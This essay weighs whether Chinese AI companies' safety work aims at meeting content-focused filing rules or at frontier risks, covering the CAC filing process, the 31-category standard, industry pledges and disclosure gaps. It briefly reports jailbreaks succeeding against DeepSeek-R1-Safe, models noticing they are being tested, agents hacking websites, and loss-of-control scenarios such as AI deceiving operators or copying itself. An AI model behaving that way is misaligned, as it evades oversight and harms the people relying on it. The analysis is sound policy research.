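# Whether Chinese AI companies' safety work aims at regulatory compliance or at frontier risks

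## The claim, and what Chinese rules require of a developer

Several of the world's most capable AI models come from Chinese companies, and Chinese law requires companies to assess a chatbot's safety before releasing it to the public. Critics say that Chinese developers test and train their models mainly to comply with national rules, that those rules mostly govern what a model says, and that the companies do little to prevent a model from helping someone build a weapon or escaping its operators' control. Others respond that the companies do this work but don't disclose it, that state-backed institutes do it, or that the rules are expanding to cover more risks.

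The claim covers what companies test, what they publish and why they do either, and each part needs its own evidence. Internal records would show what a company tests, but outsiders rarely see them. Anyone can read and count what it publishes, but a company could test a great deal and publish nothing, or publish a great deal only because an official told it to. Motive is the hardest to establish. A company that trains its model to refuse bomb recipes may be trying to satisfy its regulator, reassure foreign customers or prevent an attack, and the model behaves the same way in all three cases.

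Frontier risks are severe harms from the most capable general models: large-scale cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop it. Compliance work is safety work that a company does to meet a legal duty or an official standard. The two can overlap. If a regulator required every developer to test whether its models could help someone make bioweapons, running that test would be compliance work on a frontier risk. Whether they overlap in China depends on what the rules contain, which is fairly easy to settle by reading them.

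The kind of test a company runs also matters. A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as helping a novice troubleshoot a failed virus culture, while a refusal test checks whether the model declines such requests. Refusal training is one of a model's safeguards, along with filters and monitoring, but a model can refuse nearly every harmful request and still have the dangerous capability. This matters more for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because users can train the refusals away. A published evaluation is a specific result from either kind of test, for a named model, that anyone can read.

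The Chinese word *anquan* (安全), which appears in the titles of nearly all the relevant rules, means both "safety" and "security". Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology mostly render it as "safety", although the Chinese drafters of the main standard used "security" in their own English title. When a Chinese company reports *anquan* testing, it may mean testing related to censorship, data protection, bioweapons or defence against hackers, and readers can tell which only from the list of what the company tested.

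### The companies

Six developers come up repeatedly. DeepSeek is a Hangzhou laboratory, and the Carnegie Endowment judged that its R1 model put Chinese models at the global frontier in early 2025. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models (Tongyi Qianwen in Chinese). Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. It and DeepSeek are among the Chinese firms that have released open models with around a trillion parameters, according to an official report covered in Zaobao's *中国生成式AI用户突破7亿人 普及率超过五成* (2026). Z.ai, also in Beijing and long known as Zhipu, makes the GLM models. Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat and develops the Hunyuan models. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin, runs the Doubao chatbot.

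### Who has to comply

China's central rule is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of online content, issued it with six other bodies on 10 July 2023, and it took effect that August. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the CAC's April 2023 draft would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and outputs, a standard nobody could meet. Scholars objected publicly and companies lobbied quietly. The final Article 7 requires developers only to take effective measures to increase those four qualities in their training data.

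Article 4 sets out the substantive duties under five heads:

1. Uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and generate no prohibited content, from incitement to subversion to "fake and harmful information".
2. Prevent discrimination.
3. Respect intellectual property and commercial ethics.
4. Respect other people's rights, including their health, reputation and privacy.
5. Take measures suited to the type of service to make it more transparent and its output more accurate and reliable.

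Two academics, Zou and Zhang, say the Measures are meant to reduce the risks of public-facing services, particularly risks related to information content.

Under Article 2, the Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide services to the public in mainland China. They do not apply to a company or research institute that develops and uses the technology without offering it to that public. A model that its developer uses only internally is therefore exempt, however capable it is. This boundary is sensible for a law about public opinion, but it is odd for addressing loss of control, since a model could escape its developers' control during training or internal use, before its public release.

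Under Article 22, selling access through a programming interface counts as providing a service. It is less clear whether the rules cover products for businesses. Industry insiders have described officials applying them to tools meant only for enterprise customers.

The Measures do not mention open weights. Article 22 defines a provider as someone who uses generative AI technology to provide generative AI services, through programmable interfaces "and other means". A company that uploads a file of parameters generates no text for anyone. The person who downloads the file and builds a chatbot on it is offering the service and must comply. A bare release of weights therefore seems to fall outside the Measures, though "other means" leaves an official some room to argue otherwise. However, the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, point out that an older regulation, the January 2023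 rules on "deep synthesis" (deepfakes and other synthetic media), requires technical supporters as well as service providers to register, and a developer who helps others deploy its model might count as a technical supporter.

In practice, all six companies run chatbots for the Chinese public and must comply with the rules for those chatbots. But the assessment covers a service, including its filters and monitoring staff, and neither of these comes with downloaded weights.

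### From finished model to public launch

Article 17 of the Measures requires a company to carry out a security assessment and complete a filing if it offers the public in China a generative AI service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Regulators read this phrase to cover any typical chatbot or image generator. In a filing, the CAC assesses and registers the service before launch. The Measures give almost no detail about the process. The fullest account is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, who interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024 for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Bit Wise warns that the sources sometimes contradict one another.

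The company first registers its algorithm, a requirement that dates from a March 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms. It reports what the algorithm does and submits a self-assessment. Lawyers describe this step as largely a formality, and under the original rule a company could complete it up to ten working days after launch. When ChinaTalk published *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, the public list of registered algorithms had more than 6,000 entries, including 67 from Alibaba and three from DeepSeek.

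A public chatbot then goes through a second, much harder procedure, which Chinese lawyers call the large-model filing. The company tests its model against the official standard and assembles a dossier containing a safety self-assessment report, the user agreement, the rules it gave to the workers who labelled its training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. The self-assessment alone can exceed 100 pages. In 2024, TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee that drafts many of China's AI safety standards, allowed companies to do the assessment themselves or hire an outside agency. Almost all do it themselves, according to insiders cited in Bit Wise's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*. An in-house report needs the signatures of the firm's legal representative, the person responsible for the safety assessment and the person responsible for its legal part.

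The company submits the dossier to the local office of the CAC and gives officials test accounts to try the model before its public release. If officials dislike the model's answers, the company tunes it again and resubmits, sometimes several times. Review typically takes two to five months. ChinaTalk's reporter, posing as a student start-up, got quotes of 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (roughly 2,000 to 11,000 US dollars) from vendors offering to prepare the paperwork. Alibaba can easily afford that, but a delay of several months may still matter to it.

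Scholars disagree about whether to call this a licence. Bit Wise cites Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports lawyers' observation that many firms now merely register their assessments with local CAC offices. It contrasts her account with that of Matt Sheehan, who argues that regulators made registration work like a licence by refusing to accept it until a model satisfied them. Sheehan's description fits the interviews better for public chatbots. A company can always adjust its model and try again, but it cannot launch until the CAC is satisfied.

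The public knows least about what officials do with their test accounts, because the CAC has published no description of its own tests. Everyone Bit Wise spoke to agreed that content control comes first. This is decent evidence about priorities, but the tests could still include a few questions about explosives or pathogens.

A service that passes receives a filing number. Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen has the number ZheJiang-TongYiQianWen-20230901, which combines the province, the product and what looks like a date. According to etnet's *蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號* (2026), the regulatory records of several iPhone models sold in mainland China have included that number since 29 September 2026. If an app only calls a model that someone else has already filed, its maker follows a less demanding process and registers with the local authorities.

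The register has grown quickly. Bit Wise reports 190 filed models in August 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filed services at the end of 2025. By the end of October 2026 there were 1,245, plus 955 locally registered apps, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). These are counts of services, and one company may have many.

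A provider's duties continue after launch. If it finds illegal content, it must stop it, retrain the model to correct the problem and report to the authorities. It must also repeat its in-house assessment after an "important" update, a term the standard does not define. Article 21 of the Measures allows officials to warn a violator, criticise it publicly, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. In 2025 the CAC ran a national campaign whose targets included unfiled models. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a law-firm review of the year, finds that administrative penalties across the country were mainly for content-safety failures and failures to file.

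### The 31 categories

The company's self-assessment follows a standard that exists in two versions. TC260 published the first, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), or TC260-003, as a technical document on 29 February 2024. The second, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, is a national standard based on the first. It was issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China and has been in force since 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so a company does not break the law just by ignoring it. But its introduction lists filing as one of its uses, and a company that wants its filing accepted has little reason to depart from it. Alibaba Cloud helped draft both versions, Zhipu the 2024 one and DeepSeek the 2025 one, so these developers know in detail what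 the assessment involves.

Both versions define safety using the same list of 31 kinds of harm (the regulated content categories). These fall into five groups that correspond to the five duties in Article 4 of the Measures. The table lists the groups in GB/T 45654-2025, with the minimum number of blocked keywords and test questions a developer should prepare for each category.

| Group | Categories | Examples | Keywords per category | Test questions per category |
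|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power; harming the national image; promoting terrorism or extremism; pornography; false and harmful information | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age, occupation or health | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property; disclosing trade secrets; unfair competition | None | 20 |
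| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering someone's physical or mental health; defamation; invading privacy | None | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services such as medicine or critical infrastructure | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content; content too unreliable to help the user | None | 20 |

The minimums are concentrated in the first two groups. The developer's main test bank must hold at least 2,000 questions, and the per-category minimums account for 1,130 of them. About three quarters of those, 850, go to the first two groups. The developer can distribute the remaining 870 of the 2,000 as it likes. The keyword library must hold at least 10,000 terms and be updated weekly, and it has minimums only for the first two groups.

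The developer also builds two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each. One holds questions the model should refuse, and it only has to cover the political and discrimination groups. The other holds questions the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. It tests for overblocking, such as refusing any question that mentions Chinese history.

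The same list governs training data. A developer may not collect from a source if more than 5 percent of the sampled material is "illegal and unhealthy", a term that covers the first 29 categories. After filtering, people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96 percent must be clean, and software checks a tenth of the filtered data, of which at least 98 percent must be clean. A filter built to these instructions would remove separatist tracts and pornography, but the instructions don't require a developer to remove material such as laboratory protocols for growing dangerous viruses. Removing that kind of material would address a frontier risk.

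### How many answers may fail

For the main test, reviewers draw at least 1,000 questions at random from the bank of 2,000, put them to the model and read the answers. An answer fails if it contains any of the 31 harms, and at least 90 percent of answers must pass. With a sample of exactly 1,000, the model can therefore give up to 100 bad answers and still pass. Software grades a second sample of 1,000 using keywords or classifiers, with the same threshold. The standard defines model-generated content as the output before any further processing, so the score should reflect the model's training rather than the filters around it.

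The refusal tests use at least 300 questions from each of the two smaller banks. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

These thresholds apply to the whole sample, and no category has a pass mark of its own, so a model can pass even if it fails every question in one category. If a bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum 50 on the promotion of terrorism or extremism, a random draw of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model that fails all 25 and answers everything else acceptably scores 97.5 percent and passes. The same can happen in the refusal test. If a bank of 500 has 20 terrorism questions, a draw of 300 will contain about 12, and a model that answers all 12 but refuses the other 288 scores 96 percent and passes.

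Real filings probably have to meet a stricter bar than the standard sets. Bit Wise reports that NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, advises clients to show a refusal rate of at least 97 percent and to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions, because provincial offices often demand more than the standard does. The model in the last example would fail at 97 percent, since it could answer at most nine of the 300 questions. ChinaTalk cites a Wall Street Journal figure of 20,000 to 70,000 questions for the databases that companies run. Even with these stricter demands, the test is still an average over many questions.

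An average is a reasonable measure for common, individually small harms such as offensive or defamatory answers, because the damage is roughly proportional to their number. It is a poor measure for working instructions for making a nerve agent, because one complete answer may be enough to cause the harm, regardless of the other 999.

The testing method is also undemanding. Bit Wise noted that the May 2024 draft relies on simple questions and answers and does not require red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to trick a model into misbehaving. The final text describes a bank of questions "capable of causing the target model to produce risky outputs" as one way to improve a model during training, which suggests some provocation. It also requires providers to monitor inputs for injection and adversarial attacks once a service is running. Neither provision specifies a number of attempts,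 a method of attack or a required score for resisting attacks.

### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

None of the 31 categories names CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, though some could cover related content. A recipe for a chemical weapon might fall under promoting terrorism, endangering national security or endangering another person's health. The first group also ends with a catch-all for other content that Chinese law prohibits, which could cover both the recipe and malware. A careful developer could include questions about such content under any of these headings, and the 870 undistributed questions leave plenty of room for them, but a developer that included none would still meet every minimum.

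The cybersecurity requirements in the body of the standard concern attacks on the model. Developers must look for backdoors, audit open-source components and guard against data theft. The standard has no test for whether the model could break into someone else's network. The rules cover mass manipulation better, since false and harmful information has its own category and the duty to file depends on a service's influence over public opinion. But the assessment only checks whether answers contain falsehoods and does not measure how persuasive the model is.

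The list has no category for loss of control and could hardly have one, because its categories describe content. A reviewer who reads a thousand sampled answers would not see a system copy itself to another server or hide its behaviour from its operators, because those are actions.

TC260-003, the official 2024 Chinese document that companies used for filing, did mention most of the standard frontier risks. A sentence in Chapter 4, the general provisions, told providers to "pay close attention to the long-term risks" of generative AI, to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to focus on AI's possible use to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

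The sentence on long-term risks had little force, however. It came with no test, threshold or question bank, and it was in Chapter 4, whereas Chapter 9 required a company's safety assessment to cover the provisions of Chapters 5 to 8. A company could therefore complete its assessment and collect its three signatures without addressing deception or bioweapons.

TC260 then dropped the sentence, which appears in neither the May 2024 draft of the national standard nor the final text, GB/T 45654-2025. This does not necessarily mean that officials had lost interest in frontier risks. While the standard was still a draft, Ng pointed out in *AI Policy in China*, a talk for the Beijing-based social enterprise Concordia AI, that the same committee had just published a non-binding governance framework that discusses those risks at length. TC260 may have decided that a standard for public chatbot services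 was the wrong place for them. Whatever the reason, a developer can now meet every requirement of the national standard without testing whether its model could help build a weapon, attack a network or evade its operators.

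## The case that compliance comes first

People who hold this view say that Chinese developers define safety narrowly, and rarely accuse them of ignoring it. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, reached that conclusion at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2026. He writes in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a "compliance obligation" and seldom as a research priority of their own. He says they follow the government's rules and already find them burdensome. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. He found fairly little attention to CBRN misuse. Loss of control was largely absent from the labs' priorities, though some safety institutions were taking more interest in it.

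This account comes from one well-connected visitor. Graylin doesn't say who or how many people he spoke to about safety, or which labs they worked for, so nobody can check how many companies his account covers. Several of them told him that if Washington cared about safety, it would let Chinese labs have more computing power, because labs that are short of it cut corners. That could be a candid admission, a bargaining position or both. Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference and wrote for the same issue, agrees that Chinese discussion of safety has mostly concerned public order, but he thinks this is starting to change. Most of Triolo's examples come from research institutes, so they don't contradict Graylin's account of companies.

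Alex Colville, who studies Chinese AI, heard something similar when he visited DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and other companies in May 2026. He writes in *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, for the newsletter China Chatbot, that technicians at Moonshot told his group that AI safety research was "overrated" and that a start-up with so little computing power had little need to study the dangers of superintelligence. Colville warns that his hosts were trying to make a good impression. If so, the remark is more believable, because it was unlikely to impress foreign visitors, but it still comes from a few technicians at one company.

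### The argument from incentives

Critics can also make their case without relying on what anyone said in private. The argument has four steps:

1. A company cannot launch a public chatbot in China until it has completed a filing with the CAC.
2. The filing tests what the chatbot says.
3. Staff and computing power are scarce.
4. A company therefore spends most of its safety effort on content.

The CAC has real power over launches. Nathan Labenz, an American podcaster who spent two weeks in China in July 2026, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* that officials held up chatbot launches for about six months in 2023 while they wrote the standards. He reports that companies now deal with the CAC weekly and sometimes daily. A filing can also bring in money. ChinaTalk found that many local governments require a filing before they will pay rewards, reimburse research costs or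 subsidise computing power, and that some of these schemes advertise sums in the millions of yuan.

The focus on content is equally well supported. The national standard does not require tests on weapons, and NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*, which relays New York Times reporting, says no other law requires tests for chemical or biological weapons either. According to ChinaTalk, regulators in China have responded little to leading Chinese companies' weak results on tests for CBRN misuse.

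Scarcity is harder to establish because no public figures show how many safety staff Chinese labs have. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) examined vacancies at six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. It sorted the jobs into areas such as coding, robotics and voice but did not count safety roles separately. It found that the Chinese labs ask for an average of 1.6 years of experience, compared with 5.5 at US labs. This shows that the labs hire young people, but not whether they are short of safety staff.

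Scarce computing power explains only some of the neglect. Asking a finished model a few thousand questions about pathogens takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it. Long tests of autonomous agents and experiments on how models form goals need more, so a shortage would limit those first. Colville also found that every lab he visited, including those with plenty of computing power, habitually put off dealing with problems.

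The last step, from scarcity to neglect, assumes that compliance uses up resources a company would otherwise spend on frontier risks. This seems doubtful for the largest developers, since the ChinaTalk article concluded that the money and time a filing takes "probably barely register for major AI labs". The argument is stronger if it replaces scarcity with the premises that companies do the safety work someone rewards them for doing or punishes them for skipping, and that nobody in China has rewarded or punished them over frontier risks.

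The case that compliance comes first has to account for customers as well as regulators. One developer told Colville that the hardest part of training the company's agents was stopping them from hacking websites. This developer's team had written its own internal safety framework, drawing on the work of METR, a US non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. Engineers at the labs had been working on agent safety for months before the CAC published its opinions on the subject. An agent that breaks into websites against its developer's wishes is close to a frontier risk, but the companies also had a commercial reason to work on it, because an agent that misbehaves is a bad product. A chatbot that helps a stranger grow anthrax causes no such trouble for the company's other customers, and the company may never hear about it. On this reasoning, we should expect Chinese labs to do a fair amount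 about agents that misbehave and much less about biological weapons.

Companies also respond differently to the same rules. In Colville's tests, models from Z.ai and Moonshot were more willing to discuss sensitive subjects such as human rights in China than models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. He hypothesizes that company culture explains this better than anything the CAC does. If he is right, the filing leaves companies considerable freedom even over content. Moonshot seems to put less effort into political control, but it has not obviously redirected that effort to frontier risks, and its technicians called safety research overrated.

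In an earlier essay for the China Media Project, Colville asked how a country "so fixated on AI regulation" could trail the United States, which has very few rules, at stopping people from tricking a chatbot into giving weapons instructions. He argued that Chinese leaders see AI above all as a way to raise the country's standing, and that preventing the misuse of open-weight models would probably make them harder to obtain, which would conflict with a national strategy of releasing models openly. That would explain why regulators have not added weapons to the list of things a company must test. His explanation is an inference from official documents and speeches, and he admits that it may sound cynical.

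### What companies pay for

The filing has created a market for help with applications, which gives some idea of what companies want. On Taobao, China's largest online marketplace, vendors advertise "AI evaluation testing" that matches the CAC's requirements. One told ChinaTalk's reporter that it would write the filing documents in 15 working days while the customer worked on the model, and would refund the fee if the application failed. Others offer to keep revising the documents until they pass. Customers are paying to get an application accepted, and have to make any improvements to the model themselves.

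More established firms also sell testing. BotSmart offers to check a model's "ideological alignment" and uses its own model to grade the answers. In a white paper, the company estimates that the Chinese AI safety market was worth more than 89 billion yuan in 2024 and predicts 242 billion by 2028. It attributes most of the growth to policy. ChinaTalk's writer is sceptical of the forecast, and BotSmart benefits from a high estimate. But the company has no reason to exaggerate how much its customers care about regulation in particular.

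This evidence is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, ChinaTalk's reporter approached the Taobao vendors as a small start-up, so their offers are weak evidence of what a developer the size of Alibaba buys. Second, some compliance vendors also sell work on frontier risks. RealAI, a Chinese safety company, helps with filings, but it also offers adversarial testing and researches loss-of-control scenarios. It would not tell ChinaTalk how many customers it has. Z.ai has said publicly that it uses the compliance vendor NetEase to assess its models for dangerous capabilities before release. That statement is weaker evidence than test results would be, but if it is true, at least one leading Chinese developer pays for tests that the filing does not require.

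### DeepSeek-R1-Safe

In September 2025, Huawei and Zhejiang University released DeepSeek-R1-Safe, an altered version of DeepSeek's R1 model. They trained it to withhold "toxic and harmful speech, politically sensitive content, and incitement to illegal behavior", according to Jackson's *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules* (2025). Business Today's *DeepSeek R1 Safe AI model launched by Huawei with focus on safety* (2025) describes it as putting compliance with Chinese regulations first. The model is a useful example for critics because its developers named it "safe" when its advertised purpose was to control what it says.

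The reported success rates also fit the critics' account. The model blocked nearly 100 percent of plain requests across 14 common kinds of threat. Against jailbreaks, which disguise a request as role-play or hide it in code, it succeeded a little over 40 percent of the time, so more than half of them may have worked. Since the filing relies mostly on plain questions, such a model could do well in it and still be vulnerable to jailbreaks.

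DeepSeek-R1-Safe is weaker evidence about DeepSeek itself. Tech Edition's *Huawei co-develops DeepSeek model with stronger censorship tools* (2025) reports that neither DeepSeek nor its founder was directly involved. Jackson does not list the 14 threats, and some of them may concern weapons. The developers also claim that the altered model scores within 1 percent of R1 on tests of knowledge and reasoning. If content training reduces capability so little, a developer has plenty of room to train against other harms, which is another reason to doubt that compliance displaces that work.

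### DeepSeek's silence on V3.2

In December 2025 DeepSeek released V3.2, an open-weight model that the company ranked only slightly behind the best American ones. The accompanying technical document mentioned no safety tests before release. In Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, Shakeel Hashim concluded that the company did not appear to have run any, though he acknowledged that it might have done so without publishing the results. He thought V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but he worried that a later open-weight model will be, that users can easily remove its safeguards, and that nobody can take the weights back once they are public.

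The lack of published dangerous-capability tests for DeepSeek's V3.2 is stronger evidence that the company ran none if it usually publishes such tests. Assume a 50 percent chance, before looking for published results, that DeepSeek ran them. If a company like DeepSeek publishes the tests it runs nine times out of ten, finding none lowers that chance to about 9 percent. If it publishes them one time in three, the chance falls only to 40 percent. The lower publication rate may be closer to the truth in China, where only five of ten leading developers had recently published any safety evaluation, according to a count by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI reported by NDTV. But DeepSeek had given reason to expect more disclosure. It had joined the December 2024 industry commitments on red teaming and transparency, which Singer (2025) described in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with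 Western Companies on AI Promises*. It had also published an unflattering figure for R1's vulnerability to jailbreaks, as Colville noted in his China Media Project essay.

DeepSeek says it does safety assessments and red teaming throughout development, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*. It probably did some testing of V3.2 in any case, because the rules call for a new content assessment after an important update. So the claim that DeepSeek tested nothing is probably too strong. The more plausible criticism is that it skipped dangerous-capability tests. The missing results are a reason to suspect this, but they don't prove it. Critics sometimes overlook that distinction. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* states flatly that Chinese companies are not testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, and then cites DeepSeek's lack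 of *documented* tests.

Clement Neo, who co-founded the Singapore testing lab Neo Research, blames research priorities. He told the South China Morning Post that Western labs such as Anthropic had invested heavily in alignment research, which tries to make models reliably do what their developers intend, while Chinese labs had concentrated on capability benchmarks. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, which relays his comment, reports that a Claude model from Anthropic noticed more often than any other that it was being tested. Anthropic's research had evidently not removed the problem from its own model. Neo's explanation also differs from the one about filings, because a lab that chases benchmarks to keep up with its competitors would neglect frontier risks even if the CAC did not exist.

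### Companies outside China

Western companies offer a rough test of whether the filing rules are to blame, because they can launch at home without the CAC's approval. If the rules were the main cause, Western companies should do clearly more about frontier risks, and OpenAI and Anthropic do. Labenz says Chinese models have weaker safeguards than the leading American ones, but he thinks most of the difference would disappear if one left out those two companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) bases its grades largely on public documents, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) explains, so it partly measures openness. Its three worst performers, which all received failing grades, were DeepSeek and two Western companies, xAI in the United States and Mistral in Europe, with Mistral last.

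Broken promises are also common on both sides. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the 2024 Seoul commitments on frontier safety had fulfilled them, but it called compliance patchy worldwide. American labs that do a lot of safety work have mixed motives too. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe says in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many of their views on safety are sincere, but that they also face cheaper open-weight competitors, many of them Chinese, and stand to gain from rules that hold those competitors back. Anyone who discounts Chinese safety work because a regulator wanted it should also discount some American work for serving the company's business interests.

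Labenz offers a different explanation for the Chinese start-ups, based on conversations whose participants he agreed not to name. He says the start-ups believe they are following a path that OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested. If a level of capability has been available for a year without a disaster, they see little danger in matching it. He compares this to Meta's attitude when it was releasing its Llama models. This reasoning gets weaker as the start-ups catch up. A September 2026 Mozilla report cited by Tom's Hardware put open-weight models a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones.

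Labenz also found that established companies such as Alibaba and Tencent were more inclined than the start-ups to do frontier safety work. If compliance were using up the effort, one would expect the reverse, since Alibaba has far more registered algorithms than DeepSeek. Labenz could not determine the reason. The big companies can afford the work and have more to lose, but he also suggests that they are especially anxious not to anger the government. If so, they would be doing more than the rules require because they fear the regulator.

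## The case that frontier risks are handled out of public view or by other bodies

Defenders of Chinese developers argue that the companies test for frontier risks but keep the results private, or that industry pledges and state-backed institutes address those risks. A few argue instead that Chinese models are not yet advanced enough to pose such risks, which allows them to concede that the companies have done little. The defence often relies on unnamed sources, as Labenz's account of Alibaba and Tencent does.

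### Private testing

In September 2025 the South China Morning Post, citing one unnamed source, reported that DeepSeek evaluates its models for frontier risks internally. This is plausible because simple tests take few resources and DeepSeek had already promised to do red teaming. But readers cannot judge how close the source was to the work, and nobody outside the company can inspect the results.

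DeepSeek's public statements are less specific. Besides its general claim to do safety assessments and red teaming, the company says it is developing internal risk management systems, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). Mint reports that DeepSeek also advises people who build agents on its models to restrict the agents' permissions, isolate complex tasks and have a human approve significant operations. Neither account mentions the company testing its models for loss of control or for help with weapons or cyberattacks.

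Outsiders can check what a released model does. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations on a new DeepSeek model through its public API. DeepSeek gave the group no money, free computing power or private access, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). If a model is open-weight, outsiders can also retrain a copy to remove its refusals, which gives a better idea of what a determined attacker could get out of it.

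None of this shows what DeepSeek knew before the release, which matters a great deal for open weights. Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, gives the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. People discovered only after its release that it could produce child sexual abuse material, and copies still circulate widely though the original has been withdrawn. Outside tests can warn the public about such a model, but they come too late to stop it from spreading.

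Private testing may have publicly visible effects when it finds a risk. A company that learns its model is good at hacking might delay the release or restrict access. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai staff helped write, reports that Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The company cited the risk that attackers, as well as defenders, could use the model's abilities. It let vetted security partners test the model first and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

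But when a private test finds nothing alarming, the company releases the model just as it would have without the test. DeepSeek's ordinary releases are therefore consistent with both the newspaper's report and the critics' suspicion that it skipped the work. It would be unfair to conclude from them that DeepSeek ran no tests, but they are also no reason to believe that any tests were thorough.

In February 2026, Chinese industry insiders stressed cultural context, saying that Chinese companies were mitigating AI risks in their own way and that critics should not judge them through a Western lens, according to The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism* (2026).

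This is a fair point about content, since countries disagree about which answers are offensive or harmful. It also applies somewhat to disclosure. A company that has just given its regulator a dossier of more than 100 pages may feel that it has already disclosed enough, even if it publishes nothing like an American lab's safety report.

However, culture has little to do with whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent or copy itself to another server. Chinese researchers who test for these dangers use many of the same categories and methods as their foreign counterparts, so even if the approach is Western, some of China's best-placed evaluators have chosen to use it. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory ran its tests with Inspect, software from the UK's AI Security Institute, according to AI Frontiers. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw the laboratory's results as a sign that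 Chinese risk evaluations were converging with British and American ones.

### What the companies promised

Public commitments give outsiders something more definite to check. In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and each promised to publish a safety framework. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the framework had to state the thresholds at which the company would consider a risk "intolerable" unless mitigated. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds, and to publish its thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

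Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the original 16, although Singer reports that the organisers had approached others. Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, had joined by February 2025, according to MLex (2025).

In December 2024, the China AI Industry Alliance, which belongs to the state think tank CAICT, released China's own safety commitments, with 17 signatories including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. Under the alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), companies are to set up safety and risk management teams, test models rigorously, protect data, secure their infrastructure, be more transparent and support safety research.

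Singer found that some of the language in the Chinese commitments matched the Seoul text word for word, and thought the drafters had probably drawn on it directly. Both texts call for red teaming to identify severe threats and for openness about what frontier models can and cannot do. The Chinese commitments go further on the security of data and critical infrastructure, and they include a line on safety measures for open-source projects. The Seoul commitments centre on red lines and what a company will do if a model reaches one. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive to a government that wanted AI to lift the economy.

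It is easier to tell whether a Seoul signatory has broken its word than whether DeepSeek has. Each signatory promised to publish a document by a particular date, and anyone can check whether it exists. DeepSeek promised red teaming and transparency, which are much harder to check. If it ran a week of private tests on each model, it could reasonably say it had kept its promise on red teaming, and few outsiders could contradict it.

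The Chinese commitments have official weight. CAICT is under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also guides the alliance. Singer notes that the alliance's working groups produced a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020 that later formed the basis of China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Companies might therefore take a new pledge seriously as a preview of regulation, in which case their motive would still be compliance, but with future rules.

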